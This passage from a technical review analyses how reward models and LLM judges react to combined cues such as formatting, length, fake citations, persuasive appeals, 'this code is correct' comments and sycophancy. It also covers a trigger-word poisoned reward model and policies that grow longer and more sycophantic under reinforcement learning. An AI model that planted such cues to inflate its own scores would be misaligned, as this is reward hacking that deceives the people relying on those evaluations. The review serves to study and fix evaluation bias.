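| Headers and bold | 87% | 71% |
| List markers | 66% | 91% |
| Length | 7% | 84% |
| All three | 50% | 82% |

Most of the gap between 50% and 82% comes from length, not from the assumption that effects add. Length has no measured single effect, because nobody can remove it from a response and keep everything else the same. When Wang and colleagues increased the reward for headers, the longer responses that tend to have headers also gained reward, and only the covariance forecast could capture this. For headers themselves, adding single effects did better than the covariance forecast.

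Three further checks point the same way. The share explained by the forecast from single effects rose from 50% to 73% when Wang and colleagues added the change in the value of an ordinary sentence, which they measured by deleting one at random. When they left length out and fitted a separate coefficient for each of the four deletable features, the two forecasts came within six points of each other. Using the effect of a single header or list item, which should reflect the diminishing value of one more element on a crowded page, explained only 55%. The gap between the forecasts is therefore good evidence that the list of single effects missed something, but only weak evidence that interactions between the listed features mattered much in training.

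The saturation between headers and lists had a visible effect early on. Responses with more headers also tend to have more list markers, so a higher reward for either should increase both. Raising the reward for headers increased list markers by 0.27 standard deviations, but raising the reward for list markers reduced headers by 0.12, as one would expect if the reward model treats the two as partial substitutes. Both effects had faded by step 200.

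These results exclude two of the eight altered reward models because training against them made responses too long under a rule that Wang and colleagues had set in advance. By step 200, 48% and 30% of the responses trained against these two models hit the limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), compared with 2 to 3% under the placebo. Both models combined a higher reward for closing summaries with a lower reward for headers. When the reward for headers was higher, length increased by 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations with a higher reward for summaries, compared with 1.2 and 2.0 with a lower one. Raising the reward for summaries thus had opposite effects on length, depending on the reward for headers. This reversal would remain on any scale, but the eight models can't separate it from a joint effect of the rewards for list markers and resource lists (aliasing). When the two excluded models are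 included, the reward-based forecast explains only 15% of the change and the covariance forecast 83%.

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different training algorithm, and the covariance forecast again did better, by 75% to 55%. They also replaced the reward model with three ordinary upgrades instead of deliberately altered copies. The covariance forecast explained 66% of the change with coefficients carried over from the earlier runs and 77% with coefficients fitted to the new runs. The price forecast explained 30% with fitted coefficients.

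Forecasts of quality did not stay accurate for as long. Wang and colleagues used the covariance to predict how each altered model would change the gap between the small reward model's score and the stronger models' score. Over steps 20 to 30, the predicted ranking of the six altered models had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the observed ranking. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so a developer who stopped the trial after 30 steps would have ranked the altered models in nearly the reverse of their later order. The three upgrades kept their order throughout.

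The reversal tracked how far each policy had moved from its starting point, which was farthest when the penalty for headers was reduced. In a later experiment, the researchers recomputed the incentive to remove formatting after 400 steps with a reduced header penalty. The incentive had doubled under a strong penalty for drifting from the starting policy (β = 0.02) and changed sign under a weaker one (β = 0.005). The researchers don't know why the sign changed. Four scores measured on one policy's responses may therefore be a poor guide to the same reward model once the policy has moved.

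The formula for ideal training, in which an interaction $I$ multiplies the co-occurrence of two features by $e^{I/\beta}$, probably greatly overstates the effect of reward interactions on a real policy, at least in a setup like this one. At the β of 0.005 used in the main runs, ideal training would give a κ of 200, but the fitted values for headers, list markers and length were between 41 and 49. Longer training alone would not close the gap, because runs of 400 steps also levelled off.

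### Two persuasive sentences in one solution

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write incorrect solutions to problems from six mathematics benchmarks, with at most 100 problems from each. Fourteen LLM judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5. The researchers then added persuasive language to the same solutions, using seven techniques: Consistency (an appeal to the judge's supposed earlier verdicts), Identity (an appeal to its role as a logical model), Authority, Majority, Flattery, Reciprocity and Pity.

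A single technique usually changed the average score by a few percent. Across the four judges in the main results, Reciprocity raised the score in 23 of the 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, Consistency in 22, and Pity in only seven. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not others, and asking it to reason step by step tended to increase the inflation.

For the joint test, they tried all 21 pairs of techniques on one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B. The scores before any persuasion are the same in the joint results as in the single results for that judge, on all six benchmarks, so the gains are comparable. The strongest pair was Consistency with Identity:

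| Benchmark | Consistency alone (%) | Identity alone (%) | Sum (%) | Both together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| MathQA | 3.4 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| MMLU | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| AMC | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| GSM8K | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| SVAMP | 2.6 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 10.6 |

Averaged over the benchmarks, the joint gain is 7.8%, twice the 3.9% sum of the single effects. Hwang and colleagues emphasize that two techniques can have more than three times the effect of one. The sum is a fairer comparison, because two equally strong techniques with no interaction would already have twice the effect of one. Hwang and colleagues report joint gains for ten pairs on six benchmarks. By the rounded figures, the joint gain exceeds the sum in 59 of these 60 cases and equals it in the other.

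The effects are small on the 0-to-5 scale. On MATH, the average score was 3.57 without persuasion, 3.63 with Consistency, 3.59 with Identity and 3.79 with both, which gives an interaction of 0.14. The study reports no intervals for these averages, and only 40 problems came from AMC. The agreement across benchmarks is stronger evidence than any single row of the table.

### How far the amplification can be trusted

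The ten reported pairs are the strongest of the 21. Pity appears in none of them and Flattery in only one. The weakest reported pair gained about 5.5% on average, so the 11 unreported pairs presumably gained less, but their effects could range from mild amplification to saturation. Authority with Reciprocity, for example, is unreported, although its single effects add up to more than those of Majority with Identity, which is reported. The results establish that some techniques amplify each other in this judge, but not that persuasion techniques usually do so when paired.

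Added length might also contribute to the amplification, and Hwang and colleagues did not test neutral filler sentences. If each extra sentence raised the score by a fixed amount, the sum of the two single effects would already include both increases. Length would explain the excess only if the second sentence raised the score more than the first, or if the joint version added more text than the two single versions combined. Hwang and colleagues don't describe how they placed two techniques in one solution, so readers can't rule out that the joint version added more text. A version with one persuasive sentence and one neutral sentence of the same length would be a useful control.

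The judge had to give one overall score based on correctness, clarity, completeness and precision, so a wrong solution could legitimately earn some credit for clarity. This may be why the average starting scores were as high as 3.0 to 3.7. Because all of the solutions were wrong, the study also can't show whether persuasion weakens the penalty for an error (masking) or raises the score of any solution by the same amount. Testing this would require adding the same persuasive sentences to correct solutions.

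The interaction on any one benchmark is also removable by rescaling the scores, because each technique raises the average score both with and without the other. A judge's points have no fixed relation to preference, so the difference between 3.6 and 3.8 matters only if someone uses the points themselves, for instance to average grades or set a pass mark.

The joint results come from a single judge, and none of the 14 judges is newer than the spring of 2025. A cue can have opposite effects on different judges. The Majority cue raised Qwen 2.5 14B's scores by 1.4% on average but lowered GPT-4o's on all six benchmarks, by 4.5% on average. Four of the ten strongest pairs include Majority, so there is little reason to expect the same ranking in GPT-4o, let alone in current models.

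### Code judges and multimodal judges

Studies of code judges mostly test cues separately. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) made six kinds of superficial changes to programs in five languages, including adding comments that declared the code correct and functions that the program never used. In the main experiments, each program received one kind of change. Unused functions make a program longer and also make it look more complex, and Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two.

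They did, however, insert every cue into both correct and incorrect programs, which supplies the comparison missing from the mathematics study. For Python programs judged by GPT-4o, a comment declaring the code correct had the following effect:

| | Accepted without the comment (%) | Accepted with the comment (%) | Change (points) | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 84.7 | 92.2 | +7.5 | +0.76 |
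| Incorrect programs | 36.9 | 49.0 | +12.1 | +0.50 |

The comment helps incorrect programs more than correct ones when the effect is measured in percentage points, as it would if it masked their errors, but it helps correct programs more when the effect is measured in log odds. Moon and colleagues recorded only verdicts, so there is no underlying score to use in choosing between the two readings. Whichever scale is used, the judge accepted nearly half of the incorrect programs once they carried the comment.

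Moon and colleagues also inserted several unused functions at once, using Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. The judge accepted 36.5% of the incorrect programs in their original form, 43% with one unused function added, and 53% with eight. This experiment repeated one cue rather than combining different ones, but it shows that a judge can respond to padding that has no persuasive content.

In their study of code judges, Zhao and colleagues used some cues that combine features. One adds a confident explanation containing a subtle logical flaw, and another adds a long note in which the code's author justifies it. These are joint tests in a sense, but the study gives no single effects to compare them with.

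*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tests judges that assess answers about images for "compositional bias", a failure to consider the question, the image and the answer together. Most of its nine tests change only one of the three, but one replaces the image with a black square and the question with empty text. The benchmark also includes each removal separately. In all three cases the judge should lower its score sharply, because it no longer has what it needs to check the answer. The results give the average reduction as a share of the largest possible one, so 0 means the judge did not lower its score and 1 means it gave the lowest score.

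| Multimodal judge | Image removed | Question removed | Sum | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.266 | 0.602 | 0.913 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.423 | 0.292 | 0.715 | 0.743 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.211 | 0.403 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.278 | 1.190 | 0.988 |

Like the reward model that Wang and colleagues tested, the Qwen judge responds fairly little when either input is missing and strongly only when both are. GPT-5.1 barely responds even then. Gemini 3 Pro's joint figure must be below the sum of its single effects because the measure can't exceed 1. The measure also ignores any score that rises, so these figures are only a rough guide to the interaction. They concern missing evidence, and a judge that mishandles a blank image might still treat two style cues additively. But they do show that, within one benchmark, the joint effect can be larger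 than the sum for one judge and smaller for another.

### Combined flaws and mixed test sets

A test set described as "combined" may contain no response with more than one flaw. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests reward models with three kinds of change: paraphrases, added phrases that praise or warn about a response, and a trigger word that one deliberately poisoned model had learned to react to. For this poisoned model, the study also builds a combined set by mixing examples of all three, but each example contains only one kind of change. This suits the set's purpose of testing whether one detector can recognize all three when the kind of change isn't specified in advance. On safety-related comparisons, the detector's accuracy was 93.6%.

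A test set in which each response has only one cue can't reveal an interaction between cues, however many responses it contains. Suppose, for illustration, that a tester has 100 long responses, 100 heavily formatted ones and 100 sycophantic ones. The average result over all 300 is the average of the three single-category results. Because no response is both long and heavily formatted, that average would be the same whether the effects of length and formatting on the reward model amplify each other or saturate when combined.

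In its test with added phrases, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* appends a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. This reversed 36% of the initially correct verdicts of one Skywork reward model on the safety comparisons, and 33% of another's. A reward model of this kind scores each response without seeing the other, so the total reduction in the margin between the two scores is exactly the sum of the two phrases' separate effects. The phrases could interact only if both were in the same response. With an LLM judge that reads the two responses together, the effects may not add up, since an endorsement on one response may count for more when the other carries a warning.

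## Factual errors in well-formatted responses

A well-formatted wrong answer can outscore a plain correct one because formatting shrinks the penalty for the error (masking) or because it earns more than the error costs (outweighing). Two reward models with invented scores show why the remedies differ:

| | Outweighing model | Masking model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Plain and wrong | 1.0 | 1.0 |
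| Formatted and correct | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Formatted and wrong | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Both models score the formatted wrong answer 0.2 points above the plain correct one. The outweighing model adds 1.2 points for formatting and subtracts 1.0 for an error, whether or not the response is formatted. If a developer removes the formatting bonus, this model scores the plain correct answer 1.0 point above the formatted wrong one.

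The masking model adds 0.3 points to a correct answer for formatting but subtracts only 0.1 for an error in formatted text. Taking 0.3 points off every formatted response puts a plain correct answer 0.1 ahead of a formatted incorrect one, but the margin between a correct and an incorrect formatted answer is still 0.1. The model needs to get better at detecting errors in formatted text.

The distinction matters most when a policy formats nearly everything it writes. Every candidate then gets the same formatting bonus, which cancels out, and the outweighing model scores the correct answer a full point higher. The masking model performs worst on these comparisons.

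### How RM-Bench crosses errors with styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers in several styles. For factual chat questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer. The researchers then prompted it with 23 examples of corrupted sentences to make it insert an error, and human annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled several GPT-4o solutions to each problem and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. A fourth domain, safety, compares refusals with substantive answers, so its "wrong" responses are mostly not factual errors.

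Every answer comes in three styles. The original is detailed and uses Markdown, the markup for headings, bold type and lists. GPT-4o removed the Markdown to make a detailed plain version, then summarized that into a concise one. There is no concise version with Markdown, so the benchmark can't test whether length and formatting interact, as headers and lists did in the small reward model described earlier.

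In one example from the paper, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gives a score of 4.48 to a one-sentence answer that correctly says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowers the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raises the score to 4.66.

The longer wrong answer therefore beats the correct one by 0.18 points. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length, and the scores support that explanation, because the extra clause added 0.19 points to the wrong answer. But the model barely penalized the error even in the short version, so the length bonus had almost no penalty to mask. A smaller length bonus would only bring the two answers close to a tie, and the model would also need to learn to detect the error in any style. Measuring the interaction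 would require a fourth score, for the correct answer with the same extra clause.

### Comparing answers in the same style

Three correct and three incorrect versions give nine comparisons for each prompt:

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct answer detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
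| Correct answer detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct answer has the richer style in Easy pairs, the wrong answer has it in Hard pairs, and the styles match in Normal pairs. Liu and colleagues report the average accuracy for each group.

Hard pairs mix the two explanations. Write $M_{pf}$ for the reward margin of a plain correct answer over a formatted wrong one, and $M_{ff}$ for the margin when both are formatted. If formatting adds $b$ points to a correct answer, then

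$$M_{pf} = M_{ff} - b$$

so a negative margin in a Hard pair can come from a small $M_{ff}$, a large $b$ or both. Same-style pairs separate the two. With $M_{pp}$ for the margin when both answers are plain, the interaction contrast for formatting and error is

$$I = M_{pp} - M_{ff}$$

A positive contrast means that formatting masks the error.

Liu and colleagues show all nine cells for one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, in the chat domain. Its accuracies on same-style pairs are below, with counts calculated from the domain's 183 prompts.

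| Style of both answers | Correct answer scores higher (%) | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 83.61 | 153 |
| Detailed | 66.12 | 121 |
| Detailed with Markdown | 66.67 | 122 |

The model ranks 121 of 183 pairs correctly when both answers are detailed and plain, and 122 when both have Markdown. A test this small could easily miss an effect of a few percentage points, but the results don't suggest that Markdown makes this model worse at detecting errors.

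Accuracy is 17 points lower for detailed answers than for concise ones. Length may be masking factual errors, but there are two other possible explanations.

First, answers in the same style can differ in length. According to the benchmark's statistics, concise chat answers average 40 tokens whether they are right or wrong, but detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and detailed correct ones 351. (These averages come from a table that lists 129 chat prompts instead of 183, so they may describe a slightly different set.) A model that rewards length would favor the wrong answer in many detailed pairs, so length would outweigh correctness in a comparison meant to prevent that. The mathematics answers would give a cleaner test, since correct and wrong answers differ in average length by less than 1% within each style, but Liu and colleagues pool the three styles in their mathematics results.

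The second explanation comes from using accuracy instead of margins. Two 400-token answers differ in many ways besides the error, and each difference raises or lowers the margin. If the margins are roughly normally distributed, an accuracy of 83.6% means the average margin is about one standard deviation above zero, and 66% means it is about 0.4. Either the average margin fell by more than half, which would be masking, or the spread more than doubled, which would not.

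This model gets only 18.6% of Hard pairs right in the chat domain, compared with 72.1% of same-style pairs and 93.3% of Easy pairs. Masking alone can't explain accuracy this low. If a richer style completely removed the penalty for errors but earned no bonus, the wrong answer would only tie with the correct one, and accuracy would be close to 50%. The model must therefore give a substantial bonus for length, Markdown or both. It is unclear whether it also penalizes errors less in long answers.

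The benchmark is public, so anyone can settle this for a particular reward model without new data. The nine comparisons for each prompt come from six scores. A tester who saves those scores can calculate the contrast for each prompt, then check whether it persists in pairs of equal length.

### Reward models from 2024 to 2026

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 models in 2024, and most did worse than chance on Hard pairs. The table shows three of them, along with a reward model that Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained for *Patterning in Practice* (2026), before and after an attempt to remove its style bias.

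| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B (2024) | 86.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, original training data (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training data (2026) | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

The Skywork model had the best overall average in 2024. Its score of 46.6% on Hard pairs overstates how well it detects factual errors, because safety makes up a quarter of that score. On Hard pairs in the other three areas, the model scored 33.9% in chat, 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, an average of 31%.

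Tulu and SOLAR are almost equally good at ranking answers in the same style, but they are 32 points apart on Hard pairs. The most likely reason is that Tulu rewards richer styles while SOLAR, which does better on Hard pairs than on Easy ones, penalizes them. Their overall averages, 63.8% and 64.8%, are too close to show this difference. Recent papers often publish only such averages. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports the mean of all nine cells, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reports accuracy by domain, averaged over the difficulty levels. Readers can't tell masking from outweighing using either figure.

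Wang and colleagues provide better evidence, because they changed the reward model's response to style and measured what else changed. They estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training pairs would affect the model's losses on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. They then retrained the model with new weights, calculated from these estimates and intended to make it worse on Easy pairs and better on the other two groups. If most Hard failures come from outweighing, a smaller style bonus should correct them and leave same-style accuracy roughly unchanged.

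In the chat domain, accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on Hard pairs and fell from 90.5% to 65.5% on Easy pairs. On Normal pairs, where both responses have the same style, it moved only from 73.2% to 74.3%. The model became much less sensitive to style without becoming noticeably better at detecting errors, which is good evidence that outweighing caused most of its failures on Hard chat pairs. The results don't rule out masking, because the Normal figure pools three styles and a gain on Markdown pairs could cancel a loss on concise ones.

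Results differed in the other domains. In mathematics, Hard accuracy rose from 21.4% to 35.2%, while same-style accuracy fell by about two points. In code, accuracy did not change. The original model ranked only 52.2% of same-style code pairs correctly, so it often missed errors in code even when style favored neither response. A smaller bonus could at best bring such a model up to chance on Hard pairs. Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness in Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity. In mathematics and code, its correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

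The size of the improvement may be overstated, because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to choose the training weights and to measure the result, and they picked this setting after trying several. The change also reduced accuracy on safety prompts that sound alarming but deserve a full answer, from 96.3% to 52.2% on Easy pairs. The correct response to these prompts is usually long and the wrong one is a short refusal, so a model that had learned to score long responses lower would often pick the refusal.

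The new weights also appear to have acted mainly on length. Pairs tended to receive less weight when the preferred response had more words, and also when it had more bullets or headers. But among pairs of similar length, the relationship between weight and formatting almost disappeared. The experiment therefore provides better evidence about a length bonus than about a formatting bonus.

The closest evidence on formatting itself comes from SteerRM, another 2026 method, whose results Wang and colleagues quote for comparison. While a reward model scores a response, SteerRM suppresses the model's internal features that respond to Markdown. On Tulu-3-8B-RM, this raised Hard accuracy by 10.3 points and lowered Normal (same-style) accuracy by 0.2 points. If Markdown had been causing the model to miss many errors, suppressing those features should have improved accuracy on pairs in which both answers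 use Markdown. These pairs are a third of the Normal set, so a six-point gain on them would have raised Normal accuracy by two points, unless accuracy on the other styles had fallen.

The Gemma model scored 42.4% on Hard pairs, so a reward model trained in the ordinary way in 2026 can be as biased as those of 2024, although the Gemma model's training data also dates from 2024. The 2024 finding that even the best reward models fall below chance on Hard pairs is out of date, because stronger models now exist. Wang and colleagues credit the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which was trained on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million, with state-of-the-art robustness to length and formatting on RM-Bench. One member of the series led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues tested it in early 2026.

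A high Hard score doesn't prove that a model ignores style, because penalizing length also raises the score. The Skywork-V2 models that Fein and colleagues tested seem to penalize length.

### The same cue on the better and the worse response

Studies of LLM judges have tested other cues that make an answer look more credible. According to Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff's *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that fake references and rich formatting sway both LLM and human judges. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), which introduced a set of bias tests called CALM, adopted Chen and colleagues' approach, using book citations, websites and quotations from famous people as the references.

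CALM adds its fake citations to the worse response. If the judge then switches its verdict to that response, the citation may have earned credit of its own or reduced the penalty for the response's flaws. The switch therefore can't show masking, for the same reason that a Hard pair in RM-Bench can't. Another weakness of the design is that a judge biased against citations will score the worse response even lower and appear robust.

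Lukassen and colleagues therefore put the same cues on the better response as well. They tested seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The citation test used 150 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected response from existing preference data. The typed decision models turned out to penalize the invented citations:

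| Position of the fake citation | Median accuracy of typed decision models |
|---|---|
| No citation | 0.66 |
| On the worse response | 0.81 |
| On the better response | 0.41 |

A test with citations only on the worse response would have recorded a 15-point improvement. Lukassen and colleagues point out that this improvement would not reflect better judgment, because the verdict depends on the citation rather than the quality of the responses. LLM judges have the same problem with padding. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it, but all five LLM judges from 2026 penalized it, and the penalty did harm only when the better response was padded.

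Placing a cue on each response in turn can also measure masking, at least in a reward model. Since such a model normally scores the two responses separately, the four margins obey

$$M_{pp} + M_{ff} = M_{pf} + M_{fp}$$

where $M_{fp}$ is the margin when only the correct answer has the cue. A tester who has the margins for no cue, a cue on the wrong answer and a cue on the correct answer can therefore calculate the interaction without scoring the pair in which both have it:

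$$I = 2M_{pp} - M_{pf} - M_{fp}$$

In the masking model at the start of this section, these margins are 1.0, −0.2 and 1.3, which gives an interaction of 0.9, matching the fall in the error penalty from 1.0 to 0.1. The shortcut may fail for an LLM judge or a typed decision model that reads both responses together, so their testers need to run the version with the cue on both responses.

The published accuracies for typed decision models can't settle the question either, because whether a citation appears to hurt the better or the worse response more depends on how the effect is measured. Adding a citation to the better response lowers how often it is chosen by 25 percentage points, and adding one to the worse response lowers it by 15. But the better response was originally chosen in 66% of verdicts and the worse one in only 34%, so the better response had further to fall. As a share of those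 starting rates, the net drop is 38% for the better response and 44% for the worse one. Moon and colleagues' test of a code judge, which added reassuring comments to both correct and incorrect programs, had the same ambiguity.

Typed decision models return probabilities, which give a tester more information than the verdicts alone. In the citation test and three others, the median model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without a change of verdict on 19 to 24% of prompts, about as often as the verdict changed. In most of the tests, cues mainly affected verdicts given with low confidence. They reversed 30% of verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. A cue with a fixed value would produce this pattern even without masking. Citations on the better response were an exception, as they also reversed confident verdicts.

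The "worse" responses in these citation results were the ones that the preference data marked as rejected, not ones with known factual errors. Lukassen and colleagues note that some may be as good as the preferred ones. In a separate test, they broke the reasoning in the better response, and the median typed decision model correctly lowered that response's probability by 0.83. They did not combine the broken reasoning with a citation. Adding the same citation to the sound and the broken version of each response would show whether a reference makes these models penalize a logical error less. This test could also be run on reward models, since it doesn't depend on the order or the labels of the responses.

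## Sycophancy and response length

The claim that length amplifies sycophancy can mean that sycophantic responses tend to be longer, that reward models give higher scores for both agreement and length, or that they reward agreement more when the response is long. Only the third meaning describes an interaction between agreement and length. The first two could both be true of a reward model that simply adds the separate effects of agreement and length.

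### Correlated features and interacting effects

In an invented example, a reward model gives every response 1.0 point, plus 0.5 if it agrees with the user and 0.6 if it is long. The model scores 100 responses in which agreement and length usually occur together.

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with the user | 1.0 (40 responses) | 1.6 (10 responses) |
| Agrees with the user | 1.5 (10 responses) | 2.1 (40 responses) |

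The interaction contrast is 2.1 − 1.6 − 1.5 + 1.0 = 0. Agreeing responses average 1.98 points and disagreeing ones 1.12, a gap of 0.86, but agreement itself adds only 0.5. The other 0.36 comes from length, because 80% of the agreeing responses are long and only 20% of the disagreeing ones are. A tester who compared the 0.86 gap with the 0.5 points for agreement could mistake the difference for amplification. Agreement and length can also interact when they are uncorrelated. With 25 responses in each cell, for example, a different model could give 0.2 points for agreement in a short response and 0.9 in a long one.

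Correlation between agreement and length makes their interaction harder to estimate from responses sampled from a policy. Two of the four combinations of agreement and length contain few responses, and a nonlinear effect of length can look like an interaction. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that the relation between length and reward flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. If agreeing responses are mostly long, they lie on the flat part of the curve, where extra words add little reward. A regression that assumes a linear effect of length could then show saturation between agreement and length in a reward model that has none.

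### Are sycophantic responses longer?

In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) audited eight variants of Google's Gemini models with 350 prompts designed to invite sycophancy. The prompts fall into seven categories, including demands for praise ("egotistical validation") and false claims backed by supposed expertise ("authority pressure"). A Gemini model scored each response from 1 to 5 for sycophancy. Keough also had three other LLM judges score a sample of 1,200 responses, and compared sycophancy with length using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

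| Prompt category | Correlation between length and sycophancy | Judge votes noting that the prompt asked for nothing harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority pressure | +0.548 | 0.4 |
| Unethical proposals | +0.510 | 0.2 |
| Egotistical validation | −0.163 | 27.8 |
| All seven categories | +0.178 | 26.3 |

The correlation is also positive in the four categories not shown. The overall correlation of 0.178 is weak and accounts for about 3% of the variation in ranks.

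Keough did not control for length and offers two explanations for the correlation. The judges may be biased toward giving longer responses higher sycophancy scores, or longer responses may contain more flattery, because praise adds words. The correlation was negative (−0.163) for egotistical validation, where the most sycophantic responses were short and effusive, which is weak evidence that judge bias is not the only cause. If the sample divides about equally among the categories, each correlation is based on about 170 responses, and the 95% interval for −0.163 is roughly −0.31 to −0.01. Accounting for the prompts that recur across models would probably widen that interval.

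The last column of the table suggests another explanation. In the two categories with the strongest correlations, the judges almost always saw a harmful request, so a response with a low sycophancy score was probably often a refusal. A refusal can take one sentence, but complying means writing what the user asked for. Length may therefore reflect compliance more than flattery. Keough also had the judges score refusal, so a researcher could check this by recalculating the correlations without the refusals.

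The correlations also pool data from different models and instructions. One version of the system prompt told the model to challenge false premises, which lowered average sycophancy from 2.21 to 1.16. Another made the model write out a series of checks before answering, which lowered the average to 1.42 and presumably added text. Any effect of these instructions on length would change the correlation, even if sycophancy and length were unrelated under each instruction.

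In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction. They analyzed an existing dataset of eight language models' responses to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They kept only the 14,375 responses to posters whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. An LLM judge had labeled whether each response endorsed the poster's behavior.

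Endorsing responses were 124.5 characters (about 20 words) shorter than other responses, after controlling for the model and the post (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). Without the control for the post, the gap was only 73.3 characters, because differences between posts hid part of it. In two of the eight models, endorsing responses were not shorter on average.

The dataset also contains each model's separate verdict on whether the poster was at fault. When Lamparth and colleagues counted a response as sycophantic if the model had judged the poster not at fault, the difference shrank to 15.0 characters, with an interval that just includes zero. The two labels differ on 28% of responses. Because the verdict came from a separate query, only the endorsement label describes the text whose length they measured.

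These controls remove stable differences between models and between posts, but not differences in what the responses had to explain. Neither label comes from a human annotator, so both are also unverified. If the judge recognized endorsement more easily in short responses, for example, that could produce part of the gap.

### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

The sign of the relationship between sycophancy and length may depend on how long the honest alternative is. A response that does not endorse a Reddit poster has to explain what the poster did wrong, while reassurance can be brief. Demands for praise are similar, since "this is brilliant" is shorter than a fair assessment. For a harmful request, the honest alternative is often a short refusal. This would explain why egotistical validation resembles the Reddit posts more than the rest of the Gemini audit, although neither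 study tested this explanation.

The studies also define sycophancy differently. Keough's scale measures how far a response flatters or placates the user, so a refusal that praises the spirit of the request can score high. The Reddit label records only whether the response takes the poster's side. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes one benchmark that measures how quickly a model changes its position under repeated pressure and another that measures excessive validation of the user's self-image. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that three correlated factors fit ratings of chatbot conversations better than a single factor. Length could rise with one factor and fall with another.

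The choice of judge can affect results even when the definition of sycophancy stays the same. Keough had five people rate 73 of the responses. They treated flattery and failure to refuse as nearly the same thing: their ratings of the two correlated at 0.71, compared with 0.07 for the Gemini judge on the same responses. The judge's sycophancy scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.23. The panel is a weak standard because it included Keough and three family members, but the results suggest that another judge could find a different relation between sycophancy and length in the same responses.

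Training can also move sycophancy and response length in opposite directions. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training language models to sound warmer made them more sycophantic but also made their responses shorter (734 characters compared with 877). Sycophantic responses are therefore not consistently longer. None of these studies scored the responses with a reward model, so their correlations can't show how either feature affects a reward model's score.

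### Do reward models reward both features?

Reward models differ in how strongly they respond to sycophancy and length, and even in whether they reward or penalize them. Of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, the four newer ones seemed to penalize length, and all five often favored responses that agreed with a mistaken user. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes small tests for sycophancy and length. Skywork and ArmoRM both strongly penalized sycophancy in these tests. Skywork also penalized length, but length barely affected ArmoRM's scores. Each result is based on two or three pairs of responses, far too few to describe either model.

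Training against a reward model can increase both sycophancy and response length. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the model's sycophancy rate, measured by whether it kept its correct answers when the user disagreed, rose from 34.1% to 67.6%. In a separate experiment on length, its average response grew from 142 to 341 tokens. The main results include sycophancy only for the first experiment and length only for the second, so they don't show whether the sycophantic policy also wrote more.

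The preference for agreement probably starts in the human judgments used to train reward models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then predicted which response people had preferred:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

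Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither has more, and $\alpha_i$ is that feature's weight. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, but not always first. No single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points.

The formula has no terms for combinations of features. It gives agreement the same weight in a long response as in a short one, and in a persuasive response as in an unpersuasive one. The results therefore support a separate effect of agreement on human preference, but they can't show whether agreement interacts with other features.

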